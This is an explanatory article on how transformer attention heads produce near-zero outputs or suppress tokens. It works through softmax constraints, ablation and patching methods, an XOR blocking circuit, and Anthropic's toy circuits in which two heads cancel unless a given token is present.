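# How transformer attention heads suppress tokens and output zero

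## What an attention head computes and how its output can vanish

An attention head is the component that moves information between positions in a text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. At each position, the head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the model's working state. The weights must sum to one, so a head cannot output zero just by setting every weight to zero. Yet trained transformers contain heads that add almost nothing on many inputs, heads whose contribution another head cancels, and heads that lower the score of one particular word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have traced several of these cases, from circuits of two heads to heads in large language models. The equation for a single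 head shows why suppression is so indirect.

### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The division can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. An embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and more than ten thousand in the largest.

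This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position and updates at every layer. Each layer has several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately. Each head and each MLP reads the stream by multiplying it by its own matrix, and writes to it by adding its output vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component subtracts it.

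After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the current position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If "Rome" has a logit of 4 and "Paris" a logit of 2, "Rome" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. So each head contributes to each token's logit, and its contribution can be negative.

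### The head equation

A head applies three learned matrices to the residual stream. At the destination position $t$, the one it writes to, it computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$. At every source position $j$, a position it reads from, it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query and the key together give an attention score,

$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

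where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A softmax over the source positions turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, which a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps back to the size of the residual stream:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{s_{tk}}}, \qquad a_{tj} > 0, \quad \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} = 1.$$

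The sums stop at $t$ because this kind of language model cannot attend to later tokens. Code usually concatenates the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own $W_O$ and adding the products, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's output.

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines how much each destination attends to each source. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to a source. One can separate the two in practice by running the model once, recording all attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. The head's output is then a linear function of the vectors it reads. A head can therefore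 have little or no effect in two ways. Its QK circuit may direct attention to a source that contributes little, or its OV circuit may turn what the head reads into a vector that is small or that other contributions offset.

In a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, the QK and OV circuits together implement what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so C next". For *keep … in mind*, the QK circuit makes the destination token "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the logit of "mind". But the OV circuit has no access to the destination token. A head that raises both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* must also raise *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*, because it represents a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens, $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$. Elhage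 and colleagues often found such by-products, which they describe as bugs. To remove *keep … in bay*, the model needs a negative contribution to the logit of "bay" from outside that head, either from another head or from the direct path from the current token to the logits.

### Why a head cannot abstain

Suppose a head at the third position of a text can attend to three sources. For simplicity, let each value be a single number: 5, 2 and 1. The table gives the weights and the weighted average for four sets of scores.

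| Scores | Exponentials | Attention weights | Weighted average of the values 5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 3.91 |
| −2, 1, 0 | 0.14, 2.72, 1 | 0.035, 0.705, 0.259 | 1.85 |
| −10, 1, 0 | 0.00005, 2.72, 1 | 0.00001, 0.731, 0.269 | 1.73 |
| −100, −100, −100 | three equal, tiny numbers | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.67 |

Lowering the first score from 2 to −2 shifts attention from the first source to the other two. Both of their weights nearly triple, and their ratio stays at $e \approx 2.72$ to 1. With a score of −10, the first source gets about one part in a hundred thousand of the attention. This is negligible but not zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

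Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the three equally poor matches in the last row get a weight of one third each. Very low scores for every source therefore cannot give every source a weight near zero. Miller (2023) complained about this behaviour in *Attention Is Off By One*, a polemical blog post, arguing that softmax suits a choice among alternatives, whereas here it governs an optional addition. With the values 5, 2 and 1, the weighted average stays above 1 whatever the scores, so it cannot reach 0. Likewise, a weighted average of value vectors always lies between them, so it can be zero only if the vectors are themselves zero or lie on different sides of zero.

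The rule that every weight is positive has a few exceptions. A mask that sets a score to minus infinity produces a weight of exactly zero, whereas a finite penalty never does; *MORE* (2026), a paper on image generation, contrasts the two. In practice, though, rounding can also produce a zero. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, calculate that the exponential becomes zero once the exponent falls below about −103 in 32-bit arithmetic, or −92 in the 16-bit format bfloat16. This happens in models that use ALiBi, a method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. The lost weight then passes to the remaining positions, so the total is still one. Sparsemax and entmax, two substitutes for softmax, also allow individual weights to be zero, but not all of them at once (*From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, 2026).

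In some recent models, the attention weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash allow this by including an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Most of the cases below use the standard design, where the weights must sum to one, so suppression has to come from the values or from other heads.

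### Routes to suppression

Six mechanisms recur in the cases.

- A head attends mostly to a source whose value is near zero. If 99% of the weight goes to such a source, only 1% is left for everything else; a position that plays this part for many destinations is one kind of attention sink.
- Values cancel within one head. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the values 1, −1 and −1 give exactly zero.
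- A second head in the same layer writes the opposite vector. Heads in one layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output, so the opposition has to be present in the weights of the two heads.
- A later head reads what an earlier head has written and adds its negative, which erases it from the residual stream.
- A head lowers the logit of a token, often one that it attends to. Its output is then large, and it points away from that token's direction in $W_U$.
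- An earlier head writes something that enters a later head's query and so shifts the later head's attention away from a position or token. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence Q-composition.

Small values and cancelling values both leave a small output. Measuring the lengths of the value vectors that receive the attention tells the two apart. The attention pattern gives a clue as well, because the more a head concentrates on one source, the less the other sources can cancel. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound that makes this precise. Let a head put at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on one source $s$, let its output have length at most $\delta$, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of its longest value vector. Then

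$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 10$, the value vector at the favoured source has length at most about 0.2, because the other sources have too little weight to cancel anything larger. When attention is spread out, the bound is loose and larger values can cancel each other.

Real heads can mix the two. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) compared the directions of value vectors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of the other tokens, where −1 means exactly opposite, while the other tokens' vectors had a similarity of about +0.2 among themselves. The first token's opposition to the others was weak, but it was enough that the output was smallest when the first token received clearly less than all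 of the attention.

Elhage and colleagues found only what they called hints that later heads erase information. Some heads attend mainly to the token at their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so for certain directions they write the reverse of what they read. The researchers suggested that such heads free up space in the residual stream or delete information under particular conditions.

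### Zero output and zero effect

A head that outputs zero at some position leaves the residual stream there unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that attention to short value vectors produces a near-zero update, or no-op, because the length of a weighted average of vectors is at most the weighted average of their lengths.

How common inactive heads are depends on how one defines inactivity. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested twelve criteria on 14 models from three families. For each input, they removed the heads that a criterion selected. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. For most models, the best criterion was the size of a head's output relative to the average in its layer. The criterion used in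 earlier work, attention to the first token, missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. Exam accuracy is a coarse measure, however, because small shifts in the model's output probabilities can leave it unchanged.

A head can write a long vector and still leave the answer unchanged. The softmax at the end of the model depends only on the differences between logits, so if a head adds 3 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, all probabilities stay the same. If it adds 3 only to the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", both tokens become more probable, but the difference between their logits, which many experiments use as their only measure, does not change. Another head in the same layer or a later one can also cancel an output that is large and relevant.

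Suppose a head usually lowers a certain logit by 2 but writes nothing on one input. The model's answer on that input may still depend on the head's zero output, because its usual output would have changed the answer. "This head does nothing here" can therefore mean that its output is small, that removing the output changes nothing, or that replacing it with a typical output changes nothing, and one of these can be true of a head when another is false.

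### The tests

*Reading weights* requires no text. For a head in the first layer, the product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, which gives how much attending fully to one token changes the logit of the other. A negative entry on the diagonal means that attending to a token lowers that token's own logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers rely on summaries. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues, where mostly positive ones indicate copying, and counted 10 copying heads out of 12 in a one-layer model. They also warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some attended tokens. The table gives a head's effect when it attends to a token, but not how often it attends to that token on real text.

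*Ablation* replaces a component's output and measures the change in the model's performance. Li and Janson (2024) define the common versions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation inserts its output on another input drawn at random. If a head writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation are identical, while resampling inserts the wrong sign half of the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate replacements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is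 constant.

Ablation harms a model both by removing information, which Li and Janson call deletion, and by supplying a misleading substitute, which they call spoofing. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm, which minimizes spoofing. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, this replacement caused, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resampling. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that the outcome also depends on the performance measure and the reference inputs, which published work often leaves implicit. In studies of suppression, the choice of replacement alone can determine the result,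 because zero ablation cannot detect a head whose output is already zero.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different, matched input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves a head's output from the Louvre sentence, substitutes it into a run on the Colosseum sentence, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the sentences share their grammar and topic, the patch isolates the computation that depends on the landmark. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the original value was necessary, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree. Other heads may also compensate when one is disrupted,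 which makes the disrupted head look less important than it was. Replacing the output of heads that work against the correct answer improves performance, so a partial account of a circuit that leaves them out can appear to explain more than the whole behaviour.

*Direct logit attribution* takes the dot product of a component's output with the column of $W_U$ for a token $w$, $o_t \cdot W_U[:,w]$. A result of −2 means that the head directly lowers the logit of $w$ by 2. Models normalise the residual stream before the unembedding, so the calculation has to treat the normalisation scale as a constant. Of the ways to look for suppressing heads, this one takes the least compute, because it needs only one run of the model and no intervention. However, it measures only the direct path from the head to the logits, and it counts the head's full output even where a later head removes that output from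 the residual stream.

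## A blocking token that switches a head off: the exclusive-or example

A head can output almost nothing by attending to a token whose value is near zero. If only some inputs contain that token, it switches the head off for those inputs and leaves it on for the rest. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, built a one-layer transformer around this idea, with two heads and no MLP. It predicts the fourth character of a string from the first three, and the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT.

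The answer after Q is T if either the first character is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. No single character helps predict the answer, because each of A, B, C and D occurs in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F.

### The two heads

Head 1 handles the strings that begin with A. At the destination Q, it gives its highest score to B, which its OV circuit maps to zero. If B is present, the head therefore attends to B and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to the second character and raises the logit of T if that character is C, or of F if it is D. Head 2 handles the strings that begin with B. A blocks it in the same way, and when A is absent, it raises the logit of F for C and of T for D.

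A blocker needs a value of zero and a key that the QK circuit can detect. It can have both because $W_K$ and $W_V$ are separate matrices. The value can also be nonzero, as long as it raises T and F equally. Many heads in trained models use the first token of the text similarly, but that token is present in every input, whereas a blocker is informative because it is sometimes missing.

Shlegeris chose scores so extreme that a blocked head is silent for all practical purposes. Milder scores show how much the softmax lets through. Let the blocker have a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and everything else, including Q itself, a score of 0. On the string BCQ, head 1 then has the weights

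$$a_B = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{5}+e^{0}} \approx \frac{22026}{22026+148+1} \approx 0.993, \qquad a_C \approx \frac{148}{22175} \approx 0.0067.$$

So about 0.7% of the attention still goes to C. On ACQ, where nothing blocks head 1, the weight on C is $148.4/150.4 \approx 0.987$. Suppose full attention to C or D adds 10 to the logit of the corresponding answer. The table gives each head's effect on the logit of T minus the logit of F.

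| Input | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | +9.87 | −0.07 (blocked) | +9.80 | T |
| ADQ | −9.87 | +0.07 (blocked) | −9.80 | F |
| BCQ | +0.07 (blocked) | −9.87 | −9.80 | F |
| BDQ | −0.07 (blocked) | +9.87 | +9.80 | T |

The leak always favours the wrong answer, because the blocked head attends to the same second character as the active head and applies the opposite rule to it. But the active head puts about 147 times as much weight on that character. If T and F are the only candidates, the correct answer still gets a probability of about 99.99%.

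Any blocker score above 0, not just 10, gives the right answer on all four strings, and a higher score widens the margin. With a score of 5, the same as C and D, the blocked head puts half of its attention on the second character, and the right answer still leads by 4.9. At exactly 0, the two heads have the same attention pattern and opposite outputs, so they cancel on every string. The heads in another toy model cancel in a similar way unless one particular token is present.

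### Why skip-trigrams cannot solve it

Shlegeris devised the example as a counterexample. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer attention-only transformers as an ensemble of skip-trigrams and bigrams, which are rules that predict the next token from the current one alone. Each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to a logit whenever its tokens are present, and here the current token is always Q. Whatever the rules are, and even if they may depend on position, their combined effect on the logit of T minus that of F has the form

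$$\Delta = c + f(\text{first character}) + g(\text{second character}),$$

where $c$ comes from the bigram. The four strings require

$$c+f(A)+g(C) > 0, \qquad c+f(B)+g(D) > 0,$$
$$c+f(A)+g(D) < 0, \qquad c+f(B)+g(C) < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives $2c+f(A)+f(B)+g(C)+g(D) > 0$. Adding the two in the bottom line shows that the same expression is less than zero. No choice of $c$, $f$ and $g$ satisfies both, so no sum of skip-trigrams solves the task, however many there are.

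Shlegeris gave a geometric proof, plotting each string as a point. The first coordinate is 1 if the first character is A and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the second character is C and 0 otherwise. The strings that end in T lie at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and those that end in F lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A sum of skip-trigrams is a linear function of these coordinates, so it would have to separate the T points from the F points with a straight line. No line can do this, because each pair lies at opposite corners of a square. Such a sum can get three of the four strings right, but if it were trained with the usual loss on equal numbers of each string, it would minimize the loss by giving T and F a probability of 50% each on every string.

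The transformer escapes the proof through the denominator of the softmax. The amount that head 1 adds because of C is

$$10 \cdot \frac{e^{5}}{e^{s_{\text{first}}}+e^{5}+1},$$

which depends on the score of the first character as well. Replacing C with D changes head 1's effect by 19.7 after A but by only 0.13 after B, whereas in a sum of skip-trigrams the change would be the same in both cases. Even a single head can therefore compute something that skip-trigrams cannot, and XOR needs the second head only to cover the strings that begin with B. Rules with two earlier tokens instead of one would solve this task. Shlegeris argued, however, that for rules of any fixed length there is some task that they cannot solve and a one-layer transformer with enough heads can, because every token in the context enters the denominator.

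Shlegeris expected ordinary training to find the XOR circuit without difficulty, but did not train one. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) cites the argument in connection with a trained one-layer, two-head model that reads two names and a repetition of one of them, and must output the other. The model offers only limited support for the argument, because a sum can solve this task if rules may depend on position, as Shlegeris allowed: each of the first two names adds 1 to its own logit, and the repeated name subtracts 2 from its own.

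### Orders of preference in a trained model

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, trained a model on a task where the right contribution from one token depends on another. Their inputs were sequences of integers from 0 to 11. In the sequences that mattered, the last token was 0, exactly two of the earlier tokens were signal tokens from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice), and the rest were noise. Each of the ten unordered pairs of signal tokens had its own arbitrary correct next token, such as 3 for the pair 1 and 4, or 7 for two 3s. The model had one layer, two heads and no MLP, with query, key and value vectors of length $d_h = 5$, and it reached perfect accuracy.

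Each head had learned a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, so whenever a sequence contained two different signal tokens, each head attended to a different one.

The order also gives information about tokens that a head does not attend to. If the head with the order 2, 3, 4, 1 attends to 3, then there is no 2 in the sequence, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. Its OV circuit can therefore leave out the answer for the pair 2 and 3. The table shows an idealised version of what the two heads learned.

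| Token attended to | Pairs whose answers the head with order 2, 3, 4, 1 raises | Pairs whose answers the head with order 1, 4, 3, 2 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 2-2, 1-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 3-3, 1-3, 3-4 | 3-3, 2-3 |
| 4 | 4-4, 1-4 | 4-4, 2-4, 3-4 |

For a sequence that contains 3 and 4, one head attends to 3 and the other to 4, and each raises the logits of three answers. Only the answer for 3-4 is raised by both heads, so it gets the highest logit. This works for all ten pairs. Every token in these orders blocks the ones below it, but unlike the B in Shlegeris's construction, it has an output of its own.

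However, this task does not force a model to work this way. Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head can solve it if $d_h$ is at least 4. One such head, which can be written by hand, attends equally to the two signal tokens. For each token, its OV circuit writes 3 to the answer for that token's repeated pair and 2 to the answers for other pairs containing it. For 3 and 4, averaging gives the right answer a logit of 2, the answers for 3-3 and 4-4 a logit of 1.5, and everything else 1 or less. For a repeated 3, the right answer gets 3 and the next-highest answers get 2. The head needs four dimensions because its outputs for the four signal tokens are independent vectors. Since its attention weights never vary, the head is a sum of skip-trigrams, so the task lacks the property that makes XOR impossible for such sums.

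Even with two heads and $d_h = 1$, where each head can pass on only one number per token, the model still solved every sequence that contained signal tokens. That rules out the hand-written solution. It is less clear what such small models do instead, because below $d_h = 3$ some of them split their attention between the signal tokens in ways that the researchers found much harder to interpret.

One of the two authors later agreed that the task has this simpler solution, and said they had worked it out on paper before training anything. The author still thought that the $d_h = 1$ model relied on ordered attention, and reported that two-head models with more capacity also tended to learn it instead of the simpler method. But the author was much less impressed by the work in retrospect. It had presented the result as superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions,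 and the author now thought that overlapping contributions from two heads were not enough to justify the term. The author still found the reversed orders interesting and expected weaker versions in large language models, where heads often need to track many parts of the context at once, though the original experiments did not test this prediction.

### Reading heads from weights alone

Shlegeris also objected to the method. Elhage and colleagues had written that multiplying out the QK and OV circuits makes every parameter of a one-layer model understandable, and that one can simply read skip-trigrams off the resulting tables. They mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the source tokens, and they conceded there was no clear way to compare QK entries between different destination tokens. Shlegeris replied that a single entry has no clear meaning even for one destination. In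 head 1, a score of 5 gives C nearly all the attention when B is absent and almost none when B is present, so one can't tell what the score does without knowing which tokens occur together in the data.

Shlegeris illustrated the problem with an imaginary head that attends to nouns in news articles and raises the logits of related nouns. The same nouns also appear in Python code, where the associations would be unhelpful, so the head attends to Python keywords there and writes nothing. A list of its strongest skip-trigrams would contain the noun associations but omit the keywords, because they have high attention scores but no effect on the logits. A reader of the list therefore couldn't tell that the head is off in code. The example doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Participants in the REMIX research programme tested how well skip-trigrams and bigrams approximate real one-layer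 models, and Shlegeris described the fit as moderate but not excellent.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, answered that he thinks of the example as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, where one that binds strongly to a target can block one that binds weakly. A table of binding strengths is still correct, but one has to remember that its entries compete. Olah said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that this could produce behaviour like the XOR circuit, and he promised to add a clarification to the paper. Little disagreement about the mathematics remained. The tables do determine what a one-layer model computes, but to work it out one must apply the softmax to all the scores together rather than treat the entries as rules whose effects add up.

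They differed more over the role of data. Shlegeris concluded that interpretability should take dependence on the data as given. Olah agreed that researchers should use data, but his main concern was whether models would be safe on inputs unlike those in training, so he worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs. In the XOR circuit, for example, "B switches head 1 off and A switches head 2 off" is a complete account for the four strings, but the scores are needed to see that the unseen string ABQ would switch off both heads and leave T and F tied. Olah also recalled an informal study of arithmetic in a language model. He found neat patterns when he looked only at arithmetic expressions, but on the full training data the same components were mostly doing other things. He said he might rather train a small model on a narrow task than study a large model on one, since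 the narrow task is all the small model does.

Later work has supported parts of both positions. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the middle layers of three small character-level networks, without their embeddings. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the copying head that Kundu had measured. But when asked for the training language, Claude answered "English" every time, although only one network was trained on English. The other two were trained on Python code and on Japanese in Latin letters. In the study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts, so the weights of such networks can contain clues to their training data, even if not every model finds them.

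Olah later described another obstacle to reading weights. When features share dimensions, multiplying out the matrices produces connections between them that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points and found that the useful connections matched between networks while the accidental ones did not. In a more realistic version, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. They call the note very preliminary, but suggest that these accidental weights may be the main barrier to understanding a model's circuits across all inputs.

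The evidence for Olah's worry about narrow tasks has also grown. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on broad samples of text. One head, already known to help track the width of a line, also linked the pieces of long words and of years that the tokenizer splits in two, such as "1" and "776". But the researchers found these behaviours by looking at text, as Shlegeris would have recommended. They had to try each year in turn to learn that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, because neither attention patterns nor an analysis of the features involved revealed it.

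Another head in the same model shows why a token's score has to be compared with the other tokens' scores. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, though one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's query vectors for countries had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of their own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. The foreign city hardly matched the query, but it attracted more attention because the country's own cities scored lower.

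## Two heads that cancel unless a given token is present

In the exclusive-or construction, a token with a value of zero switches a head off by blocking it. Blocking a head can also switch a prediction on. Suppose one head always writes a prediction and a second head writes its negative. The two cancel unless an earlier token blocks the second head, so the prediction appears only when that token is present. Researchers at Anthropic worked out this circuit in 2023 while studying toy models, and it complicated their view of what a single attention head does.

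### Rules that share a first token

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the task. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. In the hard cases, all of these skip-trigrams began with the same token. For example, if 0 has occurred earlier, 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. Anthropic writes these rules as [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. Where no rule applies, every token is equally likely to come next.

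Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent because several destination tokens attend to the same source but need different outputs. As with *keep … in bay*, the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the destination. If a head attends fully to 0 from both 1 and 2, it can at best raise the logits of 4 and 5 equally, so neither can get a probability above 50%.

Nor can one head solve the task by dividing its attention between 0 and the current token. Let $o$ be the head's output on a text without 0, $a_0$ the weight on 0 once someone inserts it, and $u_0$ the vector that the OV circuit writes for 0. The softmax preserves the ratios between the other weights, so the new output is

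$$o' = a_0 u_0 + (1 - a_0)\, o.$$

When 0 is absent, the prediction must be uniform, so $o$ has to raise all logits equally. The new output $o'$ therefore gives the logits the same order as $u_0$ does. But $u_0$ is the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2, so the model cannot give 4 the highest logit after 1 and also give 5 the highest logit after 2.

The argument assumes that only the head affects the logits. In a full language model, the direct path from the current token could predict "4 after 1" and "5 after 2", and a single head could cancel those predictions whenever 0 is missing. Anthropic's toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so the direct path could not learn such rules.

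### The two-head solution

In May the researchers did not know how their models solved the task. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* describes the algorithm used by a simpler model, whose two heads are enough to learn a large number of these rules with zero loss.

- Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit of the token that would complete a rule, such as 4 for 1 and 5 for 2. It does this whether or not 0 has occurred.
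- Head 1 attends to 0 if 0 is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output.

This example uses a vocabulary of ten tokens, 0 to 9, and adds a third rule, [0]…[3] → [6]. In both heads, the current token has a score of 5 and the other tokens have a score of 0, except that head 1 gives the token 0 a score of 10. When head 0 attends fully to 1, 2 or 3, it adds 10 to the logit of 4, 5 or 6 respectively. When head 1 does so, it subtracts 10 from the same logit. All other tokens have a value of zero. The example compares the text 0 7 8 1, where a rule applies, with 9 7 8 1, where none does.

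Head 0 has the same weights in both texts. It gives the final 1 a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.980.$$

In 0 7 8 1, head 1 gives the final 1 a weight of only

$$\frac{e^5}{e^{10} + e^5 + 2} \approx \frac{148.4}{22177} \approx 0.0067,$$

because 0 takes more than 99% of the attention. In 9 7 8 1, head 1 has the same scores as head 0 and therefore the same weights.

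| | 0 7 8 1 | 9 7 8 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0, weight on the final 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Head 1, weight on the final 1 | 0.0067 | 0.980 |
| Head 0, effect on the logit of 4 | +9.80 | +9.80 |
| Head 1, effect on the logit of 4 | −0.07 | −9.80 |
| Sum | +9.73 | 0 |
| Probability of 4 | 99.95% | 10% |

When the token 0 is absent, the two heads cancel exactly, so all ten logits are zero and the softmax gives each token a probability of 10%. When 0 is present, a small part of the negative prediction remains, but larger scores and outputs can bring the probability of 4 arbitrarily close to 100%. The same two heads can implement another rule with one more entry in each head's OV circuit, provided the heads' vectors are long enough to keep the entries separate.

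Ablation is misleading for this circuit if one tests only texts in which a rule applies. On 0 7 8 1, zero ablation of head 1 removes a contribution of −0.07 and hardly changes the prediction. Head 1 therefore looks useless, although it is the only component whose output depends on whether 0 is present. After the same ablation on 9 7 8 1, nothing cancels head 0's output, and the model predicts 4 with a probability of 99.95% instead of 10%. If half of the reference texts that end in 1 contain 0, head 1's average effect on the logit of 4 is about −4.9. Mean ablation inserts this average and gives 4 a probability of about 94% in both texts, so the model no longer distinguishes them.

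### Trained models and the question of superposition

According to Anthropic, the heads in models trained on this task split the rules between them, and each takes a subset. In one arrangement that fits this description, each head predicts for one rule and cancels for the other. Head A predicts 4 after 1 while head B cancels it, and head B predicts 5 after 2 while head A cancels it. This is possible because attention scores depend on the destination token, so head A can ignore 0 when the current token is 1 and attend to it when the current token is 2. On texts with 0, ablating head A would then destroy the rule for 1 and leave the rule for 2 intact. On texts without 0, it would make the model rule out 4 after 1 and wrongly predict 5 after 2.

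In May, before they understood the algorithm, the researchers called this phenomenon attention head superposition, meaning that a layer stores more attention patterns than it has heads by spreading each pattern over several heads. They had found that the model encoded each rule in at least two heads when there were more incompatible rules than heads. In July they were no longer sure the term fit, at least in the strict sense where features are directions in activation space.

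The algorithm itself gives grounds for that doubt. It uses only two attention patterns, "the current token" and "0 if present, otherwise the current token", and has two heads to implement them. It can store many rules because head 0's OV circuit works as a lookup table, so the layer does not have to fit several patterns into one head. But the researchers' practical warning that studying a head in isolation can be misleading applies to this circuit, whatever it is called.

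Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a toy model that fits the name better. The researchers generated five "true" heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV circuits, then trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. Each of the two was a weighted mixture of the five. When the researchers plotted the mixing weights, the five heads formed a regular geometric arrangement, much like features do in toy models of superposition. The effect mostly disappeared with dense OV circuits. The experiment shows that two heads can hold a compressed version of five, but because the model received the five attention patterns as input, it doesn't show that a softmax would produce the required patterns.

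There is less evidence from models that compute their own attention. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers what it calls preliminary evidence from a small trained transformer, in which eight heads of eight dimensions copy skip-trigrams involving 12,800 classes. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began as a search for real examples in how language models recall facts. It gives a theoretical case of three tasks in two heads but leaves finding real ones to future work.

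### Rewriting a layer so that one unit does one job

If heads are the wrong units, one can try replacing a layer with an equivalent one made of better units. Participants in the 2023 summer cohort of MATS, a research training programme, designed the gated attention block for these toy models. They trained a new layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the original layer's output. For every pair of source and destination positions, each new head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight after the softmax. A penalty discourages different heads from opening their gates on the same pair.

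The team tested the block on a model with four heads and five rules that all began with 0. In the original model, four of the rules each relied on one head, and the fifth relied on all four heads together. In the gated version, which had eight heads, each rule relied on one head. The method also worked on other small models, including some with hand-written weights. The team did not apply it to a language model and acknowledged that it cannot handle behaviour spread over several layers.

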